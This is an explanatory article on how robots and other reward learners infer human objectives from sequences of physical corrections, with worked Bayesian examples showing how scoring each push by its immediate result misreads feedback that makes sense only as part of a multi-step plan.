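# Human feedback that makes sense only as part of a multi-step plan

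## How a machine infers an objective from human feedback

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a machine can infer what a person wants from what they do or say, when nobody has written the goal down. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the usual method goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and a person who wants it on the other side can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but squeezes the bag, and a second push, on the other arm, restores the bag's shape. A machine that interprets the first push by itself can infer that the person does not mind a crushed bag, or even wants one.

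The *objective* is what the person wants. Researchers write it as a reward function, a formula that scores every possible behaviour. A *reward learner* is a system that infers this formula from people instead of receiving it from a programmer. A *correction* is an intervention that changes what a machine is doing, such as a push on a robot arm. Engineers have usually treated pushes as disturbances, so the robot gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people mostly push a robot because it is doing the task wrongly. On that view, the push is evidence about the objective and should change how the robot does the rest of the task.

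### Weights, choices and beliefs

Most of this work builds the reward function from features, which are measurable aspects of a behaviour. For the grocery bag, Li and colleagues use four: reaching the right spot, keeping the bag's shape, staying clear of nearby objects, and the length of the path. The score of a path is a weighted sum,

R(path) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + … ,

where each weight θ expresses how much the person cares about that feature. The learner can measure the features. It does not know the weights, so inferring the objective comes down to estimating a short list of numbers.

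The next ingredient is a model of how people choose. A perfectly rational person would always take the option with the highest score, and a single slip would then rule out the true objective for good. Reward learners therefore assume noisily rational choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its score:

P(option | θ) = exp(β × score of the option) / sum of exp(β × score) over all the options.

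The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. Psychologists and economists use the same rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also derive it from knowing only how far a person's choices fall short of the best score on average. Given that average, this distribution is the one that adds no further assumption, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

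The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the person's choice. It starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights, multiplies each one by the probability that a person with those weights would have made that choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach for machines that observe an expert. The method keeps a whole distribution because several quite different reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, and a single best guess would hide that uncertainty.

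In an invented example, a wheeled robot is about to cross a rug to reach the far side of a room, which is worth 2 points to its owner. The learner considers two objectives equally likely. In one, crossing the rug subtracts 3 points, and in the other it subtracts nothing. The owner presses the off switch just before the robot reaches the rug. A stopped robot scores 0 on both objectives, while a robot that carries on scores −1 if the rug matters and 2 if it does not. With β = 1, an owner who cares about the rug presses the switch with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and an owner who does not care presses it with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12. The learner's belief that the rug matters therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 0.86. With β = 3, it would have risen above 0.99, so the inference depends heavily on β, which the learner seldom observes directly.

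### Reward-rational choice

The calculation ignored the fact that reward functions score the robot's behaviour, whereas a switch press, a push or a sentence comes from the person. Jeon and colleagues therefore describe each kind of feedback by the set of options the person was choosing from and a mapping, called a grounding, from each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. Feedback that fits the choice rule under such a description is a *reward-rational choice*. The set of options is often implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that guesses it wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

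With the off switch, a person can either press it or do nothing. The learner treats doing nothing as choosing the path the robot was going to take, and pressing the switch as choosing the path up to that moment, followed by standing still for the rest of the task. It can then compare the two paths, as it did with the rug.

A push has a much longer menu, namely every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment. Each displacement stands for a bent version of the robot's planned path. The mapping keeps the start and the end of the plan where they were, moves the pushed point to its new position, and spreads the change smoothly over the points before and after it:

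new path = planned path + A⁻¹ × push.

The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. If the method used ordinary straight-line distance instead, the pushed point would jump to where the hand had put it and the rest of the plan would stay the same.

The same two-part description covers demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, spoken instructions and several other signals, and researchers still use it. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a menu and a mapping for each of six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

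In both mappings, the learner scores the feedback as though it were the last the person will give. The bent path is what the robot would do if the person never touched it again. The stopped robot stands still until time runs out, although an owner may well stop a robot to roll up the rug and then switch it back on.

### Where independence enters

People give more than one piece of feedback, and a learner has to combine them. Jeon and colleagues do it by multiplication. If each piece is conditionally independent of the others given the reward, then

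P(f₁, f₂, …, f_K | θ) = P(f₁ | θ) × P(f₂ | θ) × … × P(f_K | θ),

where every factor is a noisily rational choice from its own menu.

*Conditional independence* is a narrower claim than independence. If two guests at a dinner leave their soup, the two facts are not independent, because one guest leaving the soup makes it more likely that it was too salty, and so more likely that the other left it too. But once the cook has tasted the soup and knows exactly how salty it is, knowing that the first guest left it may not help the cook predict whether the second did. In that case the two facts are conditionally independent given the saltiness, which plays the role of the objective in this example. Conditional independence fails if the second guest was copying the first, or if the two had agreed beforehand that one would eat the soup and the other the fish, because then one full bowl predicts one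 empty bowl however the soup tastes.

One piece of feedback about an objective should always help predict the next, so the pieces are not independent in the everyday sense. It is unclear whether they are independent once the objective is fixed, and there is some reason to doubt it when a person is working through a plan in stages.

It would be a mistake, though, to blame the multiplication. Probability theory has a chain rule that holds for any events whatever:

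P(f₁, f₂, …, f_K | θ) = P(f₁ | θ) × P(f₂ | f₁, θ) × … × P(f_K | f₁, …, f_K₋₁, θ).

This is also a product with one factor for each piece of feedback, and it is exact even when the person has planned every step. The factors themselves can be wrong in two separate ways.

A learner can go wrong by ignoring how earlier feedback affects the probability of later feedback. Suppose the owner of the wheeled robot has a habit of leaving it off until the evening once it has been switched off. A child switches it back on, and the owner presses the switch again. A learner that treats the two presses as independent counts the same evidence twice, and its belief that the rug matters rises from 0.86 to 0.97. Under the chain rule, the learner should instead use the probability of the second press *given the first*. That probability is close to 1 whether or not the rug matters, so the second press carries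 almost no information and the belief should stay at 0.86. Treating the presses as independent leaves the learner right about the direction of the evidence but far too confident.

The other mistake is to score the feedback by the wrong result. *Near-sighted scoring* judges a piece of feedback by its result if no more feedback follows. *Far-sighted scoring* judges it by the best result still reachable after it. The choice matters for the first push on the grocery bag, because the near-sighted result is a squeezed bag and the far-sighted result is an intact bag in the right place.

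Li and colleagues attribute the misreading of the bag to the assumption of conditional independence. Their term covers both simplifications, because the learner they criticise multiplies separate factors and also scores each push by the path that results, less a penalty for effort. That learner gets the first push wrong, even though there is no earlier feedback to drop at that point and the factor P(f₁ | θ) is the same in the chain rule as in the independent product. The error on the first push must therefore come from the scoring, and a learner that took every past push into account but scored pushes the same way would also make it.

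### How near-sighted scoring became normal

In their work on pushes, Losey and colleagues begin with a far-sighted model, in which the probability of a push rises with its Q-value, the total reward from that moment on if the robot behaves optimally afterwards. Computing that value for each candidate objective is slow because a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, and the arm has to respond within seconds at most. So they replace the Q-value with a near-sighted score, which is the reward of the bent path minus a penalty for its distance from the original path. They assume conditional independence only after this step, so that they can add up the evidence from successive pushes, and they note that Li and colleagues have since dealt with the case where pushes are connected.

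The update that comes out of these steps is simple enough to run during the task:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the robot's path),

with α a small step size. If some feature is higher along the path the person pushed towards, its weight goes up. This is sensible when someone pushes a coffee mug closer to the table and the robot should keep it low from then on. Applied to the grocery bag, the same line of arithmetic raises the weight on squeezing, and the robot replans with that weight before the second push has come.

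The shortcut can still work well. In simulations, Losey and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between the quick rule and a fuller solution computed offline. In such tasks, a single push was often enough to bring an improvement, and when each push helps on its own, near-sighted and far-sighted scores will tend to agree.

Older work on demonstrations shows that a product of separate factors is compatible with planning. Ramachandran and Amir multiply one factor per action, but they score each action by its Q-value. An expert in a dungeon game who walks away from the treasure to fetch a key gets no reward for that step, but the step has a high Q-value because the key opens the door. They justify the product by assuming that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule that picks an action from the present situation regardless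 of how that situation arose.

Under those assumptions, the current situation shows everything that matters about earlier actions, for example that the expert now holds the key or that the bag is now squeezed. Given the situation and the objective, the history adds no information, so the chain rule reduces exactly to the simpler product. It is less clear how far this applies to a person correcting a machine, because someone who is teaching reacts to how the learner understood the previous lesson. The product is then exact only if the "situation" includes the learner's current beliefs, as the person understands them, and reward learners rarely represent those.

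A similar split exists for comparisons, where a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the dominant model as adding up the reward inside each clip and ignoring where the machine ends up. In its example, the machine loses one point per step. Two clips of two steps each score −2, so the dominant model predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either. The alternative scores a clip by regret, the amount by which its moves fell short of the best ones available, so it can favour one of the two, as readers are likely to do, according to the paper. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that earlier work found regret to fit people's actual choices better. The reward-only model is still the most common, and the paper attributes its appeal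 to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it.

Current work that combines several kinds of feedback still mixes assumptions about whether people look ahead. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) score demonstrations by Q-values, but score corrections and emergency stops only by the reward of the resulting path. They therefore treat a person as looking ahead when demonstrating but not when pushing the robot. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) assume that observations are conditionally independent given the reward, and multiply together one factor for each type of feedback.

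Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use more of the context than most. They work with 876 corrections from 120 people and also treat the timing of each correction as evidence. For instance, they assume that the person saw the robot's behaviour getting steadily worse until they stepped in. This helps to predict when people will intervene. However, the learner still breaks each episode into pairs of better and worse behaviour and adds up the evidence from each pair. The pairs come from before and after a single intervention, so the sum cannot represent that one correction was made to prepare for a later one.

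### When the type of feedback is itself a choice

Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback, which assumes that the pieces are conditionally independent. They consider this reasonable when the designer controls what to ask for, say demonstrations first and comparisons later, because the person then considers only one type of feedback at a time. But they write that "the assumption breaks" once several types are available together. If a person switches a robot off when they could have pushed it instead, their decision not to push is also information. Jeon and colleagues call the selection of a type *meta-choice*.

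Adding a third option to the rug example changes what the learner infers from the off switch. The owner can now also nudge the robot around the rug, which scores 2 under either objective because the robot reaches the far side without touching the rug. With all three options on one menu and β = 1, the probability that the owner presses the off switch is about 0.11 if the rug matters and 0.06 if it does not. After a press, the learner's belief that the rug matters is 0.64, instead of 0.86 without the nudge option. The belief is lower because someone worried only about the rug would probably have used the nudge.

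Jeon and colleagues' model has two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, with a probability that rises exponentially with the score they can expect from using it, and then picks a particular push or command within that type. Each stage has its own reliability parameter, and β₀ is the one for the choice of type. They tested the model in a grid world where a robot must reach a goal and avoid lava, with a simulated person who could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction led through the lava, so the simulated person tended to switch the robot off. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became surer that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the learner could infer that reaching the goal was important because the person had not simply switched the robot off. In both layouts, a robot acting on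 the two-stage learner's objectives in new environments lost less reward than one whose learner ignored the choice of feedback type, and the difference grew with β₀.

This fault differs from the two described above. The two-stage formula applies to a single piece of feedback, which has no second piece to depend on. The simple product uses the wrong set of options here, because it lets the learner compare the off switch only with doing nothing, when the person was also comparing it with a push. As with feedback that is part of a plan, this feedback makes sense only in light of something the learner has left out.

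The experiments also tested the opposite error, in which the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random (β₀ = 0) but the learner assumed the choice was deliberate. The learner's beliefs then diverged sharply from the correct ones, and acting on them led to worse outcomes. When the simulated person was at least moderately deliberate, an inaccurate value of β₀ did little damage to the learner's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if people turn out to be poor at choosing between types of feedback, it is safer for the learner not to assume that they choose well. Because the simulated people followed the choice rule by construction, the experiments show how much harm the error would do, but not how often it would occur with real users.

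## Feedback that is bad alone and good as part of a plan

Most methods that learn from corrections assume that a correction makes things better. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes several that treat the corrected path as closer to what the person wants than the original. Losey and colleagues derive their quick update from the same assumption, that the corrected path scores higher on the person's objective than the robot's planned path. The assumption fails for the first push on the grocery bag, which leaves the bag squeezed but was still the right push to make.

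### When a harmful push is the right one

A smaller version of the grocery bag shows exactly when this happens. Two robot arms hold a bag between them. Both start at position 0 and should reach position 1. A person has two turns to correct them. On each turn she moves one arm forward by 1 or does nothing, and on the second turn she can also pull back the arm she moved on the first. She scores the result by

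score = average position − w × gap between the arms,

where w is how much she minds a squeezed or stretched bag. Leaving both arms at 0 scores 0, moving both to 1 scores 1, and moving only one scores 0.5 − w. That last figure is −1.5 for a careful person with w = 2, and 0.5 for a careless person with w = 0.

Feedback is *instrumentally bad* if it meets two conditions under the person's true objective:

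- Stopping there would leave a worse result than giving no feedback at all.
- No sequence of feedback open to her ends with a higher score than the best sequence that starts this way.

The careful person's first push is instrumentally bad feedback. Stopping after it would score −1.5 instead of 0, but the best sequence moves both arms, so it has to start with one of them. The same holds for any w above 0.5. If a careless person makes the same push, it is an improvement on its own. A learner therefore cannot tell whether feedback is instrumentally bad by inspecting it, because that depends on the objective the learner is trying to infer.

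The two conditions imply that more feedback must follow the push. Her best sequence scores at least as much as doing nothing, since she could have left the arms alone, and stopping after the push scores less than doing nothing. The definition also needs a small penalty for each intervention. Without it, once the arms were in the right place, pushing one away and pulling it back would score the same as leaving it alone, and so would count as part of a best sequence.

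The feedback a person gives depends largely on what she is able to do. She squeezes the bag only because she has to move one arm at a time, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of attending to both. With a handle that moved both arms together, she would have no reason to squeeze the bag. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead of the robot. Someone steering the bag around a hat could then pick up the hat.

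Whether the plan is worthwhile also depends on how much the intermediate results count. Li and colleagues give them some weight because a person would not crush the groceries just to make one fewer correction. If the squeezed bag has weight α, the careful person's plan scores 1 − 1.5α, so she should start it only if α is below two thirds. Above that, she does better to leave the arms where they are.

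### Four look-alikes

A person who means to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt it by accident, which Losey and colleagues call an unintended correction. Such a slip is hard to tell from a plan when the person then repairs it. Suppose the careful person only wants to steady arm 1 but knocks it forward. Her best move now is to push arm 2, which scores 1, whereas pulling arm 1 back scores 0. She makes the same two pushes as someone who planned them, so that episode alone can't show whether the first push was a slip. Repeated episodes can, because slips vary in direction and a planned push recurs. The two-arm handle would also help, because it would end planned squeezes but not accidental ones. Confusing the two does limited harm here, since in both cases she repaired the bag and so evidently cares about its shape.

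Guarding against accidental changes can make a learner more likely to misread plans. Losey and colleagues propose a guard that updates only the feature that a correction changed most. A push on arm 1 raises the average position by 0.5 and the gap by 1, so this rule would ignore the progress in average position and learn only from the squeeze, which changes the gap.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people supervising a highly competent robot were more prone to correct it unnecessarily. These pushes go where the person intends, so a filter for unsteady hand movements would not catch them.

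**A change of mind.** Losey and colleagues accept that objectives can change from day to day, but their model holds the objective fixed during a task. Suppose she thinks the bag is full of towels, pushes arm 1, hears eggshells crack, and pushes arm 2. For a learner whose objective consists of position and gap, w has gone from 0 to 2 between the pushes, although one could argue that she never wanted broken eggs and has only learned what is in the bag. The way she treated earlier bags helps to identify this case. A planner would have restored the shape of every bag from the start, while someone who has changed her mind will have left some squeezed and may go back to them. Later bags do not help, because from now on she will push the arms in turn, as any careful planner would.

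A correction can express a wish the learner has no feature for. Suppose there is a puddle under arm 1, and the learner has features only for position and gap. The person pushes the arm clear of the water but leaves the bag squeezed. This could look like carelessness or like the first half of a plan. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates β, the reliability number in the choice rule, separately for each correction. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, the estimates were close to 0 for every feature it did have. Learners with a fixed β drew conclusions from those corrections anyway. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) warns that one correction is very little evidence when so many different features could be missing.

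A poor fit to the known objectives is an unreliable way to tell a missing feature from a plan. The careful person's first push fits the careless objective very well, so this test would not detect anything unusual. A planned step that is worse on every known feature, such as backing both arms away from the goal to get round a cupboard, would be wrongly taken as a sign of a missing feature. The end of the episode is more informative. If there was a plan, the final result scores well on the known features and the detour helped achieve it. If a feature is missing, some loss on the known features remains unexplained at the end. For example, if the missing feature is whether the floor is wet, the person will accept that loss again on wet floors but not on dry ones.

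**Deliberate exaggeration.** Suppose she has noticed that the robot adopts only part of each correction, so she pushes arm 1 to 1.5 to make it settle at 1. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reviews earlier findings that people use feedback to communicate what they want and adapt their signals to compensate for the way a robot learns. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) makes the related point that the behaviour earning the most reward is generally not the one that reveals the most about the reward.

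Exaggeration is the closest of the four. If the situation includes the learner's beliefs, an exaggerated push can even satisfy both conditions of the definition, since it is harmful alone and starts the best sequence available with that learner. But a planned squeeze works by changing where the arms are, so it would make just as much sense with a robot that never learned and simply stayed where she put it, whereas exaggeration would be pointless with such a robot. An overshoot is hard to classify when it might also be making room for the second arm to pass. Changing the learner would settle it. If the robot starts to adopt corrections in full, an exaggerated push should shrink back to 1, while one that makes room should stay at 1.5.

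Some people do think about teaching in stages. Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 participants videos of two robots learning, one cleaning a room and one moving a box of medication, and asked how they would help. Some of the 204 answers gave an order, such as cleaning the nearest patch of dirt first, then the farthest, then leaving the room. Others proposed deliberately holding back once the robot had begun to learn. The participants could not intervene, so their answers are evidence of plans but provide little evidence of how often real feedback does temporary damage.

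### Three learners and the same two pushes

Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to a person being careful or careless, uses the choice rule with β = 1, and ignores effort. It then sees her push arm 1 on the first turn and arm 2 on the second.

A *near-sighted learner* scores each push by where it leaves the arms. On the first turn she could push arm 1, push arm 2 or do nothing. These score −1.5, −1.5 and 0 for a careful person, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for a careless one. The probability of pushing arm 1 is therefore

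careful: e^−1.5 / (e^−1.5 + e^−1.5 + e^0) = 0.223 / 1.446 = 0.154

careless: e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 1.649 / 4.297 = 0.384.

On the second turn, she can push arm 2 (score 1), do nothing (0.5 − w) or pull arm 1 back (0). The probability of pushing arm 2 is

careful: e^1 / (e^1 + e^−1.5 + e^0) = 2.718 / 3.941 = 0.690

careless: e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 2.718 / 5.367 = 0.506.

Multiplying the probabilities for the two turns gives 0.106 for careful and 0.194 for careless. The learner's belief that she is careless is therefore 0.194 / (0.106 + 0.194), or 65%. The second push was evidence that she is careful, but it was too weak to outweigh the first.

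A *whole-plan learner* compares complete plans by their final score. It considers five of them: both pushes in either order, either push alone, and nothing. The probability of the plan she followed is

careful: e^1 / (2e^1 + 2e^−1.5 + e^0) = 2.718 / 6.883 = 0.395

careless: e^1 / (2e^1 + 2e^0.5 + e^0) = 2.718 / 9.734 = 0.279.

This makes her 59% likely to be careful. The figure depends a little on how the learner counts plans. It rises to 62% if the learner lists all nine ways of filling the two turns, including waiting before a push and pulling an arm back.

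A *far-sighted learner* takes one push at a time, like the near-sighted one, but scores it by the best result still reachable. After a push on either arm, that is 1. If she does nothing on the first turn, she has one turn left. A careful person would then do best to leave both arms at 0, while a careless one could still push an arm and get 0.5. The first push now has probability

careful: e^1 / (e^1 + e^1 + e^0) = 2.718 / 6.437 = 0.422

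careless: e^1 / (e^1 + e^1 + e^0.5) = 2.718 / 7.085 = 0.384.

Nothing can follow the second push, so its probabilities are still 0.690 and 0.506. The products are 0.291 and 0.194, which makes her 60% likely to be careful.

| Learner | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | After one episode | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-sighted | 0.106 | 0.194 | 65% careless | 95% careless |
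| Whole-plan | 0.395 | 0.279 | 59% careful | 85% careful |
| Far-sighted | 0.291 | 0.194 | 60% careful | 88% careful |

The near-sighted and far-sighted learners both multiply one factor per push, and they use the same values for three of the four numbers in the products. They differ only in the probability that a careful person would make the first push, which is 0.154 for the near-sighted learner and 0.422 for the far-sighted one. That difference alone reverses the conclusion, so the near-sighted learner's error comes from judging the first push by its immediate result, not from multiplying separate factors.

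The error gets worse as the learner trusts the person more. With β = 3, the near-sighted learner is 97% sure after a single episode that she is careless. Jeon and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the learner treats a choice as a strict constraint and keeps only the objectives under which the chosen option was at least as good as the alternatives. If the learner scores the first push near-sightedly, the constraint is 0.5 − w ≥ 0. This rules out every w above 0.5, including the true value of 2, and no later push can restore the true value.

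### Why more data makes it worse

If she does the same thing in five episodes, the learner multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. For the near-sighted learner, the odds of careless to careful are 1.83 to 1 after one episode and 1.83⁵, or about 20 to 1, after five. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) reproduces a common scale on which odds below 3 are worth no more than a bare mention and odds above 20 are strong evidence. Five short episodes therefore take this learner from evidence barely worth mentioning to roughly the threshold for strong evidence, in favor of the wrong conclusion.

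A person who follows the choice rule with β = 1 will not do the same thing every time, so five identical episodes may seem contrived. Suppose she is careful, looks ahead, and makes mistakes at the rate the rule predicts, so that she sometimes does nothing, or pushes one arm and pulls it back. Averaged over everything she might do, the natural logarithm of the near-sighted learner's odds still moves towards careless by 0.36 per episode, and the odds reach 100 to 1 after about thirteen episodes. With the same behaviour, the far-sighted learner's log-odds move towards careful by 0.26 per episode.

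These averages distinguish a systematic distortion from noise. Noise can make a single update wrong. If the careful person pushes arm 1 and then forgets arm 2, even the far-sighted learner concludes, at odds of about 5 to 1, that she is careless. But she does something like this in only about 5% of episodes, and the other episodes outweigh these, so more data corrects the error. In a systematic distortion, the average update points the wrong way, so more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion.

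*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that when none of the available hypotheses is correct, a learner's belief concentrates on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how much worse, on average, a hypothesis predicts the data than the process that produces them. Here both hypotheses are wrong because they assume the person doesn't look ahead, and she does. The divergence is 0.62 per episode for the hypothesis that she is careful and 0.26 for the hypothesis that she is careless. The second predicts her choices better, so the learner comes to believe that she is careless.

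A learner in this position may at least notice eventually that something does not fit, as in an example from Steinhardt and Evans's essay on inferring values from behaviour. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumes that she plans optimally, with an unknown amount of random error, and after six days it is very confident that she does not care about the task. When she finally does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to random error and returns to roughly its initial belief.

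Estimating the amount of randomness would not help the near-sighted learner in the same way. Under its model, a careful person makes the two pushes with probability at most 0.13 for any β, while a careless person with β = 5 makes them with probability 0.44. The learner would therefore conclude that the person is careless and that her choices involve very little randomness.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that a system has identified a person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that correctly identifies the goal can predict only one more day correctly, and it would lose that advantage if it were slightly wrong about how the plan works.

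A learner in this state would do better to ignore the feedback, since one episode lowered its belief in the truth from 50% to 35%. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, including cases of the opposite mistake, where the person looked only a few steps ahead but the learner assumed full planning. Treating biased people as merely noisy could lead to worse beliefs than not learning from them at all. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias and the wrong strength still did better than one that made the standard assumption.

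### Stopping after the first push

A robot that learns during the task updates after the first push, before it sees the second. At that point, the near-sighted learner favours careless by 0.384 to 0.154, or about 2.5 to 1, while the far-sighted learner favours careful by 0.422 to 0.384, or 1.1 to 1. The far-sighted learner's odds are rightly close to even, because both kinds of person have good reason to start by pushing an arm. The near-sighted learner draws a firm conclusion from a push that gives very little evidence about w.

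The whole-plan learner can also form a belief at this point by adding up the probabilities of the plans that begin with a push on arm 1. With its list of five plans, the total is 0.427 for careful and 0.449 for careless. Its belief is also near even, but it leans slightly toward careless, which is wrong, because pushing one arm and leaving it there appeals more to a careless person.

The situation is worse if the data never go beyond the first push. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people are much easier to get than long records of one person. Five separate first pushes alone would give the near-sighted learner odds of 95 to 1 in favour of careless. The far-sighted learner would have odds of only 1.6 to 1 in favour of careful, and would need to see what came next to learn much more.

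If she lets her second turn pass without making the second push, leaving the bag squeezed, the far-sighted learner shifts to odds of about 5 to 1 that she is careless, because a careful person would hardly ever leave it like that. This inference assumes that people make the corrections they think are needed, which they don't always do. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* found that people supervising an incompetent robot tended to withhold necessary corrections. With such a robot, the learner can't tell a careful person who has given up from a careless one who is satisfied.

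### How much the example depends on its assumptions

The learner can get the right answer without assuming that she has perfect foresight. Suppose it assumes that she expects to have her second turn with probability p, and scores the first push as a mixture of the near-sighted and far-sighted results. After the first push alone, it favours careful only if p is above 0.8, but after both pushes, p only has to be above about 0.42. So a learner that must act between pushes needs a better idea of how far ahead people look than one that can wait.

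Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the expected error in the inferred weights is at most proportional to the mismatch between how the learner thinks people choose and how they really choose. For a wrong planning horizon, the mismatch is in turn limited by the difference between the assumed and the true discount factor, the number that sets how much future reward counts. A slight misjudgement of how far ahead people look should therefore cause only a slight error in the weights, and their simulations supported this. The result guarantees little when a near-sighted learner gets feedback from someone who plans, because the learner assumes a discount factor of 0 when the true one is close to 1. The proof also requires that an action which has become less likely as a weight grows does not become more likely again.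 Without that condition, Hong and colleagues can construct cases where a tiny mismatch produces an enormous error.

The example also gives the learner only two possible people to choose between. If w can be any value from 0 upwards, the near-sighted learner finds w = 0.19 most likely. The far-sighted learner always finds a larger w more likely, but it can hardly distinguish 2 from 20, because anyone who minds the gap fairly strongly will make the same two pushes. It correctly infers that the shape of the bag matters, but it can't tell how much.

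Multiplication is harmless here partly because the example is simple. The positions of the arms show everything that matters about the first push, and the person does not adapt her second push to what she thinks the robot has learned. The arms also stay where she puts them. If the robot acted on its belief between turns and squeezed the bag further, she would face a different second choice. It also matters that the person has to put things right herself, whereas the robot does so in the far-sighted model that Losey and colleagues start from.

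Above all, the example assumes that she plans. If she chooses each push by its immediate result, 0.154 is the correct probability for a careful person and the far-sighted learner has the wrong model. With these numbers, the learner would still drift towards the truth by about 0.14 per episode, because what she does on the second turn outweighs its misreading of the first, but this isn't guaranteed in another task.

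## Sequences of physical corrections to robots

The careful person with the grocery bag is hypothetical, but Li and colleagues created a similar situation for real participants, who had two robots to steer and could correct only one at a time. They then gave the same corrections to three learners: one that considers the whole sequence, one that takes each push separately, and one that looks only at the finished path. Researchers first developed learners that take each push separately, and the tasks they used to test them help explain why these learners had seemed to work well.

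### Learning from one push at a time

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) introduced the learner that scores each bent path and adds up the evidence as if the pushes were independent. In the experiment, ten people corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in a third. Participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from them than when it only gave way and returned to its plan. On average, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7 with learning and 1.7 without. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict.

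A near-sighted learner had little chance to go wrong in these tasks. In each one, the robot had only one unknown weight to learn, such as the weight on keeping the cup upright, so a push that improved the cup's angle could not mislead it about any other weight. Even a simulated person who pushed according to the far-sighted rule caused little trouble. Losey and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost compared with the path the person wanted. On a normalised scale, it was 0.62 for the near-sighted learner and 0.55 for a fuller solution.

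When a robot is learning two weights, a push meant to correct one can also change its estimate of the other. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wants the cup lower but also tends to pull it towards her body. A learner that updates every weight after each push starts to infer that she wants the cup near her, and she has to undo this with later pushes. She corrected this robot on 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

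Twelve real people had the same experience in a study by Losey and colleagues. Asked whether some corrections were "just meant to fix the effect of previous corrections I gave", participants reported more of this undoing with the robot that updated every weight. But when only the height of the cup was wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned the right height less accurately.

A study that assumed corrections were conditionally independent had already found some that depended on earlier ones. People made those corrections to fix teaching that had gone wrong. But someone steering the grocery bag knows before the first push that they will need a second to put the bag right.

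### From pushes to paths

Li and colleagues convert pushes into paths much as the earlier work did. The first push bends the robots' planned path smoothly. The second push then bends the path that the first one left behind, and so on:

path after push i = path after push i−1 + μA⁻¹ × push i.

The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path, and A links neighbouring points as before. A person who makes K pushes therefore produces K paths, each of which the robots would follow if she made no further pushes.

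The robots learn nothing within this calculation, but in the complete method they update their beliefs after a correction and plan a new path. The next push responds to that new plan, which does not appear in the chain of bent paths. The mismatch should be small if the pushes come in quick succession, and larger if the robots have time to act on their updated beliefs.

### Scoring the whole sequence

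Li and colleagues give each candidate objective θ a score, which they call the *accumulated evidence*:

D(θ) = Σ α^(K−t) × R(path after push t; θ) − γ × Σ (size of push t)²,

with both sums running from t = 1 to K. The final path counts in full, the path before it counts α times as much, the one before that α² times as much. With three pushes and α = 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At α = 0 only the final path matters, and at α = 1 all the paths matter equally.

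The second sum penalizes effort, and γ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty counts against any objective under which some of the pushes would have been unnecessary, because people do not usually push a robot without a reason.

The score then goes into the noisily rational choice rule, with whole sequences as the options. Strictly, the denominator of that rule should add up exp(D) over every possible sequence of K pushes. Because pushes vary continuously, this is an integral that is very hard to compute, so Li and colleagues replace it with its largest value:

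P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(D\*(θ)) = exp(−[D\*(θ) − D(θ)]).

D\*(θ) is the highest score possible under objective θ with K pushes. The difference in the brackets is how far the person's actual pushes fell short of that score. The smaller this shortfall is, the more probable the objective becomes.

The independent learner also adds the rewards of all K paths. It calculates a probability for each push and multiplies them. Each probability rises exponentially with the reward of the resulting path minus a penalty for effort, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If α = 1, the two learners' sums of rewards are identical. A minor difference is that one learner measures effort by squaring the size of the push, while the other squares the change in the path.

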